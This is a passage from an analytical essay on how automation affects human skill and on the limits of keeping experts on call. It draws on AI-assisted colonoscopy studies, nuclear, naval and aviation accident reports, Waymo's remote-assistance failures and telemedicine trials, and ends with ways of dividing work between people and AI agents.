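The Polish and Norwegian results differ, but the plausible ranges for their odds ratios overlap between 0.76 and 0.89. If the true effect were the same in both countries, chance alone would produce a gap this wide about 7 times in 100. An odds ratio of 0.8 would fit both studies and would lower a detection rate of 28 percent to about 24 percent, a drop that would matter to patients. The Norwegian study is therefore weak evidence that experienced doctors lose nothing. The low end of its range corresponds to a fall in their detection rate from 28 percent to 23 percent.

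The studies also measured different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the experienced Norwegian doctors did their last-phase examinations, on average, about four months after their examinations with AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors stop using the software, which would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill. If they are right, the Polish study is the better guide to what happens when a tool that people use every week suddenly fails.

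The experienced Norwegians may also have depended less on the software, since they found no more polyps with it than without it, and some disliked its sound signal. The Norwegian study, unlike the Polish one, did not count adenomas under 5 millimetres, so it would not detect the effect if doctors who are used to AI mainly overlook tiny growths. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, said in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* that researchers still need to confirm the effect.

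### Radiologists, and what clinicians fear

Radiology has more evidence about reliance on AI than about performance without it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined how radiologists used software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30 percent of the clots it flagged in the first year and 12 percent in the second. They may have become less critical or learnt that the software was usually right. Because they still had the software, the figures don't show how well they would read a scan alone. In an experiment with breast X-rays that Budzyń and colleagues cite, readers detected less when they expected computer support, which again suggests reduced attention more than lost knowledge.

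Scientific American reported in June 2026 that 70 percent of nurses and 77 percent of physicians in an American survey worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The figures appear to come from a survey by the publisher Wolters Kluwer, which sells clinical reference tools. In an American Medical Association survey, 88 percent of physicians were at least mildly concerned about skill loss, and those early in their careers were more concerned.

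These surveys measure only worry. Nobody tested the respondents' skills, and people are poor judges of this kind of loss. The accountants who had forgotten how to handle fixed assets were not worried until their software was gone. Respondents may also have read about the Polish study, in which case their answers partly reflect its findings.

### A trial that could settle it

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials. A good one would randomly assign doctors to get the software either at the start or a year later. Both groups would work through the same months, so a suspended screening programme or a surge in new patients would affect them equally. The researchers would switch off the first group's software on randomly chosen days and compare their work on those days with that of doctors who had never had it. They would record withdrawal times and count serrated lesions as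 well as adenomas. After a year they would remove the software from the first group and keep measuring. If the group's performance had declined, a quick recovery would suggest a change of habit, and a slow recovery would suggest a loss of skill.

By the formula used earlier for rare harms, detecting a fall from 28 to 25 percent would take about 3,400 colonoscopies in each group if every doctor had the same underlying rate. If doctors typically differ from the average by about six points and each contributes 100 colonoscopies, it would take about 10,000 colonoscopies from 100 doctors in each group. Measuring every doctor's rate beforehand would reduce these numbers considerably, but six or even nineteen doctors would still be too few.

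A second examination of the same patient would give a more direct measure. If another doctor repeats the colonoscopy straight away, researchers can calculate the share of adenomas the first doctor missed, and differences in how many adenomas each group of patients had matter much less. The University of Thessaly's *Colonoscopy Training With or Without Artificial Intelligence Among Endoscopy Residents*, a randomised trial with a crossover that began in February 2026, uses this miss rate. It has only ten participants, all trainees, so it mainly tests never-skilling.

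None of these measures covers the case where the software is running but fails to mark something, which is likely to be more common than a day without it. Researchers could test for this by showing doctors recorded examinations that contain growths the software is known to miss. Doctors would watch them with the software on, once before they start using it at work and again a year later. Everyone would see the same recordings, but the test couldn't measure how well a doctor steers the camera.

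## Accident investigations and simulated emergencies

After an emergency at a reactor or on an airliner, investigators can use recordings and witness accounts to reconstruct what people saw and did, sometimes to the second. By contrast, a doctor who overlooks a growth may never find out. Accident reports show what handling the exception required, what the people present didn't understand, and whether someone who did understand could have helped in time.

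### Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at a nuclear reactor on Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island pieced together what followed. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, but its fuel still gave off heat and had to stay under water. A relief valve opened to let off pressure and should have closed after 13 seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

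The plant's owners had installed a control room light for this valve after it stuck open a year earlier. But the light showed only that the control system had sent a signal to close the valve, not whether the valve had closed. The operators assumed the valve had closed.

Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and began adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators were watching the level in the pressuriser, a tank of water and steam that controls the pressure in the reactor. They had learnt never to let it fill completely, because the pressure is then hard to control. The level was rising, so after about two and a half minutes an operator switched off one pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. Soon the water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed more water up into the pressuriser. The operators took the rising level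 to mean that the reactor had plenty of water, and started draining some off.

Other instruments showed signs of a leak. The pressure was falling, and the drainpipe below the valve reached 285°F. Under one procedure, 200°F meant the valve was open, but a small leak had kept the pipe hot for weeks, so the operators discounted the reading. More than 100 alarms went off within minutes, and one operator later said, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel."

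The operators did reach an expert. George Kunder, the head of technical support and the duty officer that night, arrived at 4:45 after a telephone call. He had never seen the pressuriser level so high with the pressure so low, and he couldn't explain it either. Shortly after 6:00 he joined a conference call with two managers and a representative of Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's supplier. The representative asked whether anyone had shut the backup valve behind the relief valve. The operators shut it at 6:22, but the commission couldn't establish whether his question was the reason. A supervisor arriving for the next shift may have suggested it, or the operators may have run out of other ideas. By then some of the fuel rods had burst, and it took almost another hour to restore the emergency water supply.

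Kunder was at the plant for 97 minutes before anyone stopped the leak. He had more training than the operators, but he was looking at the same misleading instruments and had missed the first 45 minutes of the accident.

The knowledge the operators needed existed elsewhere. *The Need For Change* (1979), the commission's report, describes an incident at the Davis-Besse plant in 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open and operators cut back the emergency water for the same reason. That reactor was running at only 9 percent power, and no serious harm followed. Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but it sent none. In Garicano's model, operators get knowledge from experts by asking for it. Here the experts would have had to volunteer it, because the operators didn't know there was anything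 to ask.

The operators never had the understanding needed to handle an exception like this leak, so the accident isn't evidence of skill decay. Operators at the plant had scored above the national average in their licensing exams, but their training gave little attention to how a reactor works. The supplier's simulator couldn't show the pressuriser level rising while the pressure fell.

### Procedures that start from symptoms

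Federal inspectors concluded that the operators would have prevented the accident if they had followed their procedure for a loss of cooling water. That may be true, but for more than two hours the operators didn't know they were losing cooling water, so they didn't think the procedure applied. The commission also found the procedure confusing.

Lochbaum (2016), in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants*, explains that procedures at the time of the Three Mile Island accident required workers to diagnose the cause of an accident before they could know which steps to take. The industry later reorganised its emergency procedures around symptoms. Operators check whether the plant is still performing the few functions that keep any reactor safe, such as removing heat from the fuel, and follow steps to restore any that have failed, whatever the cause. Such procedures could have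 required the operators at Three Mile Island to keep the emergency pumps running whenever the temperature and pressure showed that the water was close to boiling, even if they didn't know that a valve was open.

This moves the judgement from an operator working in the middle of the night to engineers who have months to think. The engineers can still be wrong. A week after the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors to keep at least two main coolant pumps running if the emergency water supply came on. In July it told them to switch the pumps off instead.

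Symptoms can also mislead. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, a technical review from the period, judged that the new approach could work in theory but raised the concern that different accidents can share symptoms.

### When the procedures don't quite fit

Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, tested how crews coped with that problem. They asked whether operators need only read and follow the steps, or must also understand what is happening. At each of two nuclear plants, 11 crews faced simulated emergencies during their regular training. Some crews were working shifts at the time, and others consisted of licensed office staff. Roth and colleagues videotaped the crews and analysed 38 runs, looking for useful things people did that the current step hadn't told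 them to.

In one emergency, water leaked from the reactor into a low-pressure cooling system. That system's relief valve discharged into a tank inside the containment building, and the tank burst. The first radiation alarms therefore came from inside that building, as they would if a pipe had broken there, and the procedures led crews to the instructions for a broken pipe. Later a pipe in the low-pressure system burst in another building. By then the only guidance was a step to identify and isolate the leak.

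Eight of the 11 crews worked out that one leak explained everything. Two concluded there were two separate leaks, and one knew only that something was wrong with the low-pressure system. With three failures among only 11 crews, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 6 to 61 percent.

An early alarm had pointed to the low-pressure system. Five crews noticed it and checked the related instruments, although no procedure required it, and four of them identified the trouble early. Of the six that missed the alarm, four learnt of the problem only from a telephone call after the pipe had burst. In a real plant that would have been too late to isolate the leak.

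Five crews started with an implausible explanation, and three of them later found a better one. Each time, the better explanation came from someone other than the person who had proposed the first. This is one reason to bring in an expert on call, even one who knows no more than the crew.

Another emergency included a leaking relief valve that the instruments showed as closed, much as at Three Mile Island. The crews were also cooling the reactor, which lowers the pressure as a leak does. The procedures didn't mention the leak, but most crews found it.

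Some steps looked like simple checks but required understanding. In one, the crew had to say whether the pressure in the steam generators was stable or rising. If it was falling because of the crew's own cooling, the correct answer was still yes, because the check was meant to detect a fault. Someone who just read the gauge would have answered no and followed the wrong branch of the procedure.

In one version of the emergency with the leaking valve, after crews restored the water supply to the steam generators, the procedures sent them back to steps that would have cut it off again. Most crews realised this and skipped the steps. The procedure writers had foreseen such cases and wrote in their guide that "some judgment is required by the operator".

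That judgement could also be wrong. Two crews decided not to turn on the emergency water supply because they blamed the falling pressure on their own cooling, when the valve was leaking. In another version, a note allowed crews to turn on the supply if conditions got worse. Most didn't realise that the decision was theirs, and let conditions worsen to a limit that triggered explicit instructions.

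The experiment shows that even careful symptom-based procedures can depend on operators who understand the plant. It doesn't show how often, because Roth and colleagues chose emergencies that the procedures wouldn't fully cover. All their crews had studied how reactors work, so we can't tell how much worse operators who could only follow steps would have done, or how many real emergencies they would have handled well.

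### Minutes to respond

The crew of the destroyer USS John S. McCain had much less time than the operators at Three Mile Island. Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the ship was sailing through busy waters near Singapore. Touchscreens on its bridge controlled the steering and the engines, and sailors could transfer either control from one station to another. According to the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, the captain saw at 5:19 that the helmsman was struggling to manage both course and speed, and ordered the sailor at the next station to take over the speed.

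The steering also went to the other station by mistake. The helmsman reported a loss of steering, but nothing had broken. As ISHN's *Collision that killed ten sailors was due to insufficient training* explains, the steering was in a backup mode that let one station take control without the other's agreement. The crew tried to slow down, but the two throttles were no longer linked, so the propellers pushed unevenly. The ship swung left into the path of a tanker, the Alnic MC. They collided at 5:24, killing ten sailors.

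In findings reprinted by PassageMaker, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) said that the written instructions for the controls didn't explain how to transfer them between stations. The NTSB also found that the crew didn't follow the emergency procedure for lost steering, which included warning nearby ships. Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision* reports from Singapore's investigation that several of the sailors on watch had come from another warship with significantly different controls. The tanker's crew assumed the destroyer would pass safely ahead of them.

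Because of the touchscreens, an ordinary order to share the work had become an exceptional problem. An expert on call ashore could hardly have helped, since the ships collided within three minutes of the turn. The captain, an expert at handling ships, was on the bridge but was not an expert on this software. Someone who knew the screens well might have seen at once that the other station had control of the steering.

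The NTSB blamed poor oversight by the Navy for the lack of training, and found that the design of the touchscreens made such errors more likely. It recommended that bridge crews show they can use all the system's functions, including the transfer of steering and engine control. The Navy added courses and tests in ship handling for its officers. In 2019 it announced that it would replace the touchscreen throttles on its destroyers with physical ones, which sailors preferred. Sailors can see and feel the position of a physical throttle, so they need to know less to use it.

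On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and the autopilot disconnected. Two co-pilots were flying while the captain rested. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning that its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. Recovering from a stall requires lowering the nose. The aircraft crashed about four and a half minutes after the trouble began, killing all 228 people on board.

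According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French accident investigators, the crew had a procedure for unreliable airspeed but didn't connect it with what was happening. The original fault had largely passed within about a minute, when the airspeed readings returned and the aircraft was still high above the sea. The chief investigator said in DW's *Pilot error, sensors blamed* (2012) that the co-pilots never understood that the aircraft had stalled.

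A stall warning sounded for 54 seconds and then stopped, although the stall was getting worse. The aircraft's computers treated very low airspeed readings as invalid and silenced the warning. When a pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. Someone who didn't understand this could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

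The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, just as the warning stopped. He had less than three minutes to work out what had happened and failed to do so. Bainbridge had warned that anyone taking over from automation needs to know what the system has been doing. An expert who arrives in the middle of an emergency also has to catch up on this, even after resting only a few metres away.

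AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. They may therefore never have had the skill they needed. In Casner's simulator tests, other airline pilots also had trouble recognising failed instruments. But an investigation of one crash can't prove that automation had eroded the pilots' skill, because it can't show how the same crew would have performed with less automation in their careers.

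### What accident reports leave out

Investigators rarely write long reports about crews who lose their airspeed readings, fly by hand for a minute and land safely. Other crews had done this on the same type of aircraft before flight 447. The destroyer's touchscreen system had also run for years without a major incident, because sailors found ways to make do with it.

Airlines became far safer while cockpits became automated. According to Boeing figures cited by the Flight Safety Foundation, commercial jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than 5 in 1969. For 2021 to 2025, IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, or about 0.18 per million. That is roughly 1/200 of the 1959 rate, though IATA's figure also includes propeller aircraft.

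Automation didn't cause all of this improvement. The accident rate fell in the 1960s, before computerised cockpits, and later improvements also came from better engines, better training and work on runway safety. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* credits the technology introduced with each generation of aircraft, but Airbus sells that technology. Still, the accident rate kept falling as automation spread, which would be hard to explain if automation had made pilots so much worse that it did more harm than good.

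Loss of skill can still cause accidents while the overall rate falls. Suppose aircraft without automation would have 1 fatal accident per million flights. Automation cuts this to 0.1 per million on ordinary flights, but on one flight in 10,000 it unexpectedly hands control to the pilots. If unpractised pilots crash in one of every 1,000 such handovers, this adds another 0.1 per million. The total is 0.2, so automation has prevented 80 percent of fatal accidents. But if well-practised pilots would crash in only one of every 5,000 handovers, the total would be 0.12. Lack of practice would then account for 40 percent of the accidents that still happen with automation.

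These numbers are invented, but they show that the safety record and the accident reports can be consistent. An airline could be right to automate and still make a mistake by letting its pilots get out of practice.

Measuring automation's net effect would require comparing similar flights with more and less automation, and counting both the accidents it prevents and those it causes. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) tracks accident rates by aircraft generation, which is a start. A fair comparison would also have to account for the airline, the route, the year, and other improvements between generations.

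To measure the harm from lost practice, airlines could randomly assign extra hand-flying to some pilots, then compare how the two groups handled every unexpected handover, including those that ended safely. Crashes would be too rare to use as the measure. By the formula used earlier for rare harms, distinguishing a rate of one crash per 1,000 handovers from one per 5,000 would take about 14,700 handovers in each group. At one handover per 10,000 flights, the two groups would need nearly 300 million flights, or more than seven years of the world's air traffic. It would be more practical to use flight recorder data to measure, for example, how far the aircraft strayed from a safe speed and height before the pilots regained control. Researchers could also give both groups the same surprise failures in a simulator, provided the pilots hadn't rehearsed them.

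## Services that keep experts on call

At Three Mile Island, the duty officer reached the plant 45 minutes after the accident began and couldn't explain what he saw. A service that keeps experts on call is meant to do better, but it depends on five steps. The operator or machine must notice the exception, then call for help. The call must reach an expert who is free, the expert must get an accurate picture of the situation, and someone must act on the advice in time. If each step works 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five work only 77 percent of the time.

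### Noticing the exception and calling

Waymo runs driverless taxis in American cities. The cars do all the driving, and remote staff give advice when a car requests it. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the staff don't continuously monitor any vehicle, and a car can reject their suggestions. In February 2026 about 70 of them were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 vehicles.

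This saves a great deal of labour, but a car won't call for help with a problem it doesn't detect. California banned Waymo from its freeways in November 2026 because its cars kept driving into construction zones. Three of them entered one active closure on Highway 101, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Later that month Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). If the cars mistook the closed lanes for open road, more remote staff would have made no difference.

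After the Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required every American nuclear plant to have a shift technical advisor on site. The advisor needed a degree or equivalent education and had to have studied how the plant behaves in accidents. He or she had to reach the control room within ten minutes, work out what was happening and advise the shift supervisor, but didn't operate the controls. NRC staff considered this the best short-term way to supply the missing expertise, but let plants propose alternatives.

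An advisor who took ten minutes to arrive would have been too late to stop the Three Mile Island operators from cutting back the emergency water, but would have had about two hours to correct the mistake. An advisor in the control room can also notice something the crew has missed without being asked, much as fellow crew members did in simulations by Roth and colleagues.

### Reaching someone who is free

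Later changes made the advisor less separate from the crew. A 1985 policy described by the NRC let one person serve as both senior operator and advisor if they had a suitable degree or a professional engineer's licence, though plants could still keep a separate advisor. In 1986 the commission told its staff to start work on a rule that would require new senior operators to hold a degree starting in 1991, but this never became a requirement.

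An engineer who also works as a senior operator stays in practice, which an expert on call may not, but has other work to do in an emergency. Even a separate advisor can be given other work during one. NRC's *Information Notice No. 91-77* (1991) describes an emergency in which the staff on duty struggled to classify the event, notify the authorities, follow the emergency procedures and fight a fire at the same time. The control room telephones weren't working properly, so the shift supervisor sent the technical advisor to another part of the plant to telephone the plant manager.

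NRC's *Issue 175* reports an industry survey in which 93 percent of respondents said they had reviewed their staffing after this notice. Such a review can reveal that a plan gives one person two jobs at once, even if it doesn't add anyone to the shift.

Waymo had the same problem on a larger scale. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that they can go. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. In a filing to state regulators, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal. Agents took longer to answer, and some cars waited at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m.

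The cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, though some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. The county transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), referred to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice as many cars as Waymo had in the area. It also reported that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

The city's emergency services couldn't get through either. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) says that dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent most of the time on hold, once for most of 53 minutes. One stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire. According to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about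 that second car at 5:46 p.m. Six months earlier, the mayor also had to text the company during an emergency, after five hotline calls got no effective response.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. That seems mostly right, since the software detected uncertainty and requested checks, but Waymo had also chosen to require those requests. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, and that the company had introduced the checks as a precaution when its service was much smaller.

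### How long callers wait

An expert with as many operators as the span formula allows has no spare time, so can't keep up when questions arrive unevenly. The expert can't use quiet periods to answer questions that haven't been asked yet, and when several questions arrive together, they form a queue.

Let ρ be the share of time the expert is busy. If questions arrive at random and the answers vary a good deal in length, the average wait before the expert starts on a question is

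ρ / (1 − ρ),

measured in average answering times. The table applies this to the earlier help desk before it had its tool, when each answer took 12 minutes and 25 operators filled the expert's time.

| Share of time the expert is busy | Operators per expert | Average wait, in answering times | Average wait at the help desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5 | 1 | 12 minutes |
| 80% | 20 | 4 | 48 minutes |
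| 90% | 22.5 | 9 | 1 hour 48 minutes |
| 95% | 23.75 | 19 | 3 hours 48 minutes |

Raising the number of operators from 20 to 22.5 more than doubles the wait. With 25 operators, the queue would keep growing. If every answer took exactly 12 minutes, the waits would be half as long but would still rise steeply as the expert's free time ran out.

Sharing experts shortens waits considerably. If four experts take questions from one queue and each is busy 90 percent of the time, the average wait is about two answering times, compared with nine for a single expert who is equally busy, because all four are rarely stuck on long questions at once. A large firm can therefore keep its experts busier than a small one can without making people wait longer. This is an advantage of remote help, since a specialist who serves ten hospitals by video has less idle time than ten specialists who each serve one.

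### When everyone calls at once

Sharing experts on call works because operators' problems are usually unrelated. However, a power cut, a software update or a change in the law can give all of them the same problem on the same afternoon.

Suppose 100 operators each handle one case an hour, 5 percent of the cases are exceptions, and each exception takes an expert 0.2 of an hour. The work comes to

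100 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 1 expert.

If exceptions rise to 20 percent, it comes to

100 × 0.20 × 0.2 = 4 experts.

A firm with only one expert would receive 20 questions an hour and answer five, so 30 would be waiting after two hours. Even if exceptions then fell back to 5 percent, new questions would take up all of the expert's time and the old ones would never be cleared. With two experts, 20 questions would be waiting after two hours, and clearing them would take another four hours. San Francisco received the most reports about Waymo cars between 6 and 8 p.m., after the company had suspended its service.

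The calculation assumes that operators work on other cases while they wait. A robotaxi can't, so it sends fewer new questions, but it blocks the road while it waits, which leads to more calls from bus drivers and fire crews.

If half of those 7,000 crossings had fallen within a single hour, and each had taken 30 seconds of an agent's time, Waymo would have needed roughly 29 agents working on them for the whole hour. A pool of 70 could have coped only if its other work, in every city it served, took up less than about 58 percent of its time. Outsiders can't check this estimate against the real figures. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies his staff asked refused to say how often remote workers help their vehicles.

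The shock can also prevent cars from reaching the experts on call, in which case extra agents don't help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco power cut knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights.

Waymo has since made changes to reduce the number of requests. An alert now goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and staff can mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer. This makes sense because 829 cars were sending requests about the same power cut, and one person could have updated them all. But a car that sends fewer requests will also be less likely to request help at an intersection where it has misjudged the traffic. Waymo can see a backlog of requests, but it may never learn of a wrong decision that didn't cause a crash.

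### Giving the expert an accurate picture

Stroke care offers the best evidence that the quality of the link to the expert matters. A specialist has to decide whether to give a patient a clot-dissolving drug, which can prevent disability but can also cause bleeding in the brain. Many hospitals have no such specialist on site. In the STRokE DOC trial, Meyer and colleagues randomly assigned 222 patients to video assessment or telephone advice from a remote specialist. NEJM Clinician reports that the treatment decision was correct for 98 percent of the video group and 82 percent of the telephone group.

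A specialist on the telephone depends on what the local doctor notices and thinks worth mentioning, while one on video can watch the patient try to lift an arm. But the time from the call to a decision averaged 65 minutes by video and 55 by telephone, and brain cells die during the extra ten minutes.

Patients in the two groups did about equally well after 90 days. This is only weak evidence against video, because the video group had more severe strokes to begin with and the trial was small. Video led to about 16 more correct decisions per 100 patients. Even if one in five of those decisions had changed how well the patient recovered, the difference would have been about three patients per 100, which a trial of this size would almost certainly fail to detect. An editorial quoted by HealthDay also cautioned that the local doctor might apply the advice incorrectly or have no stroke unit to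 send the patient to.

Stroke suits this arrangement in other ways. A hospital can have its doctors call about every suspected stroke, so they needn't judge which ones are unusual. Patients seldom arrive in large numbers at once, and the drug can still work some hours after the stroke begins.

An expert can also get a simple question wrong and make the outcome worse than if nobody had consulted them. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, reports that the car sent a remote agent a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus still had its stop arms out. Nobody was hurt.

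Senator Markey's staff suggest that a slow connection may have given the agent an outdated picture. They also criticise Waymo for using agents abroad who have no American driving licence, but this agent was in Michigan. Waymo says the typical one-way delay within the United States is 150 milliseconds, which would hardly matter to a stationary car waiting for a yes or no. It would be more useful to know what the agent could see, how long they looked, and how many other cars were waiting. An agent who joins only when the car requests help has just moments to find out what has been happening.

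The case also casts doubt on the assurance all seven companies gave Markey's staff that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. A vehicle requests advice when its software has low confidence about what to do, which is also when it is least able to detect that the advice is wrong.

### Acting in time

Some exceptions leave so little time that the expert has to be nearby. Sedasys, a machine from a Johnson & Johnson company, gave the sedative propofol to healthy adults having a colonoscopy or a similar examination. Too much propofol can stop a patient's breathing, so in the United States an anaesthesia professional often gives it. Sedasys let the doctor and nurse doing the examination sedate patients without one. It monitored the patient's oxygen and breathing, checked whether the patient still responded to prompts, and reduced or stopped the drug at signs of trouble.

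The US Food and Drug Administration approved Sedasys in 2013, on condition that an anaesthesia professional was immediately available to help. This was sensible, because a patient who has stopped breathing can suffer brain damage within minutes. But it also reduced the savings, because the closer an expert has to be, the less a firm gains by not having the expert do the work. A large hospital with anaesthetists in nearby operating rooms could meet the condition at little extra cost, while a small clinic might have had to pay someone to stand by. Johnson & Johnson withdrew the machine in 2016 after poor sales. The condition was probably not the only reason hospitals didn't buy it, and the withdrawal doesn't show that the machine was unsafe.

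Intensive care involves both emergencies and slower decisions. Hospitals without enough specialists have used video to bring in remote ones, and early results were encouraging. In 2011, Lilly and colleagues found that hospital mortality at one American medical centre fell from 13.6 to 11.8 percent after remote monitoring began. As in the Polish colonoscopy study, other changes may have contributed. Critical Care Reviews notes that most of the early evidence was observational. It also covered services ranging from continuous monitoring by doctors with authority to intervene, to scheduled rounds where doctors only gave advice.

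The TELESCOPE trial tested scheduled rounds in 30 intensive care units at Brazilian public hospitals. According to ISGlobal, half the units carried on as usual, and half also had a daily video meeting with an experienced specialist to review their patients. The specialist also held monthly meetings about the unit's performance. HealthDay's *Tele-ICU Rounds Ineffective in Shortening ICU Stay for Patients* (2024) reports that patients' stays in intensive care were no shorter. Deaths did not fall significantly either.

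TELESCOPE is much better evidence than the before-and-after studies, but it is about a different service. Daily rounds have the advantage of not depending on local staff to notice an exception. However, a patient who gets worse an hour after the round may have to wait until the next day for the specialist's view. Local staff also have to carry out the advice, and a unit short of nurses or equipment may not be able to. TELESCOPE gives hospitals good reason to doubt that scheduled advice alone will help, but it doesn't show whether a specialist who watches all day and can give orders would save lives.

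### Paying for spare experts

A firm that wants to withstand the shock in the earlier example needs four experts instead of one. If an expert costs twice as much as an operator, the wages of 100 operators and one expert equal 102 operators' salaries. With four experts they equal 108, about 6 percent more. The extra experts are worth hiring if the harm they prevent each year would cost the firm more than six operators' salaries.

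The same protection looks more expensive once software replaces the operators. If the software costs a tenth as much as the people did, going from one expert to four raises the total from 12 salaries to 18, an increase of 50 percent. The extra experts still cost six salaries and may prevent at least as much harm as before, but they are now much more tempting to cut.

In ordinary weeks, the four experts would be busy only a quarter of the time. They could spend the rest on routine cases, which would keep them in practice and cover some of their cost. This only works if they can drop those cases the moment calls come in, as a doctor can with a pile of test results but a senior operator can't with a reactor in trouble. Firms can also reduce the need for spare experts by giving operators or machines something safe to do while they wait. For example, a car that can pull over out of traffic can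 wait much longer for an answer than one that stops in an intersection.

California has tried to make autonomous vehicle companies provide faster help. Regulations adopted in April 2026 require the companies to respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds and let local officials order vehicles out of an emergency area, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) describes a further law with fines of up to $10,000 when a vehicle obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes.

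According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version of that law would have required at least one remote worker for every three passenger vehicles. With all 3,000 of its cars on the road, Waymo would have needed 1,000 people on duty instead of 70. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* calls such requirements arbitrary. This is a good objection to a fixed ratio, because the number of people a fleet needs depends on how often its cars request help and how long each request takes to answer. One person for every three cars would be wasteful if each car requested help once a day.

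Regulators could instead limit how long a car may wait for an answer, and test compliance with a drill in which hundreds of cars request help within the same hour. San Francisco has already asked for joint emergency exercises with the companies. But a company could pass such a drill by programming its cars to request help less often. The drill would therefore also need to include situations that call for help, such as a closed lane or a police officer's hand signal, and count how many cars drove on without requesting it.

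## Tests and incident reports on AI agents doing the routine work

Waymo's cars drive themselves and contact a person for advice when the software is uncertain. Companies now divide some office work in a similar way, using AI agents. These are programs built on language models that carry out tasks with many steps, such as writing and testing software, without a person directing each step. Other ways of sharing work between people and AI require different skills from the people.

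### Three ways to share work with AI

In a *referral* arrangement, the AI does the routine cases and people handle the exceptions. These people must be able to solve problems that the AI could not, often after joining halfway through. The arrangement works only if a person or a system detects the exceptions.

In an *advisory* arrangement, a human operator does the work and the AI acts as the expert, as it did for health workers in Kenya and Nigeria. The operator has to describe the case accurately and judge whether the advice makes sense. Ide and Talamàs expect that advice-only AI will help the least knowledgeable workers most, but these workers may find it hardest to spot bad advice.

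In a *supervisory* arrangement, the AI handles both routine cases and exceptions, while people set its goals, watch it and stop it if something goes wrong. These people must judge work they haven't done and perhaps couldn't do. Bainbridge's argument applies most strongly to them because they practise on neither kind of case.

A workplace can shift gradually between these arrangements without anyone deciding to change. A programmer might start by asking an agent for advice, then let the agent write code and correct its mistakes themselves, and eventually approve its work after a glance.

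### How much work AI companies hand over

Some of the most detailed figures come from AI companies' reports on their own staff. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that AI generated a quarter of Google's new code in October 2024 and three-quarters by the time of the article, with human developers reviewing it. Yet Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant overall acceleration of AI research and development, and found that people remained involved even where AI was automating parts of the work.

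These findings are compatible, because a developer can decide what to build and reject the agent's early attempts while the agent still writes every line. The share of code that AI wrote therefore doesn't show how much of the work it did alone. A month later, Google DeepMind's chief said AI's help in building newer AI models was a major factor in the lab's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He may have meant that AI sped up particular steps, which need not speed up the whole process.

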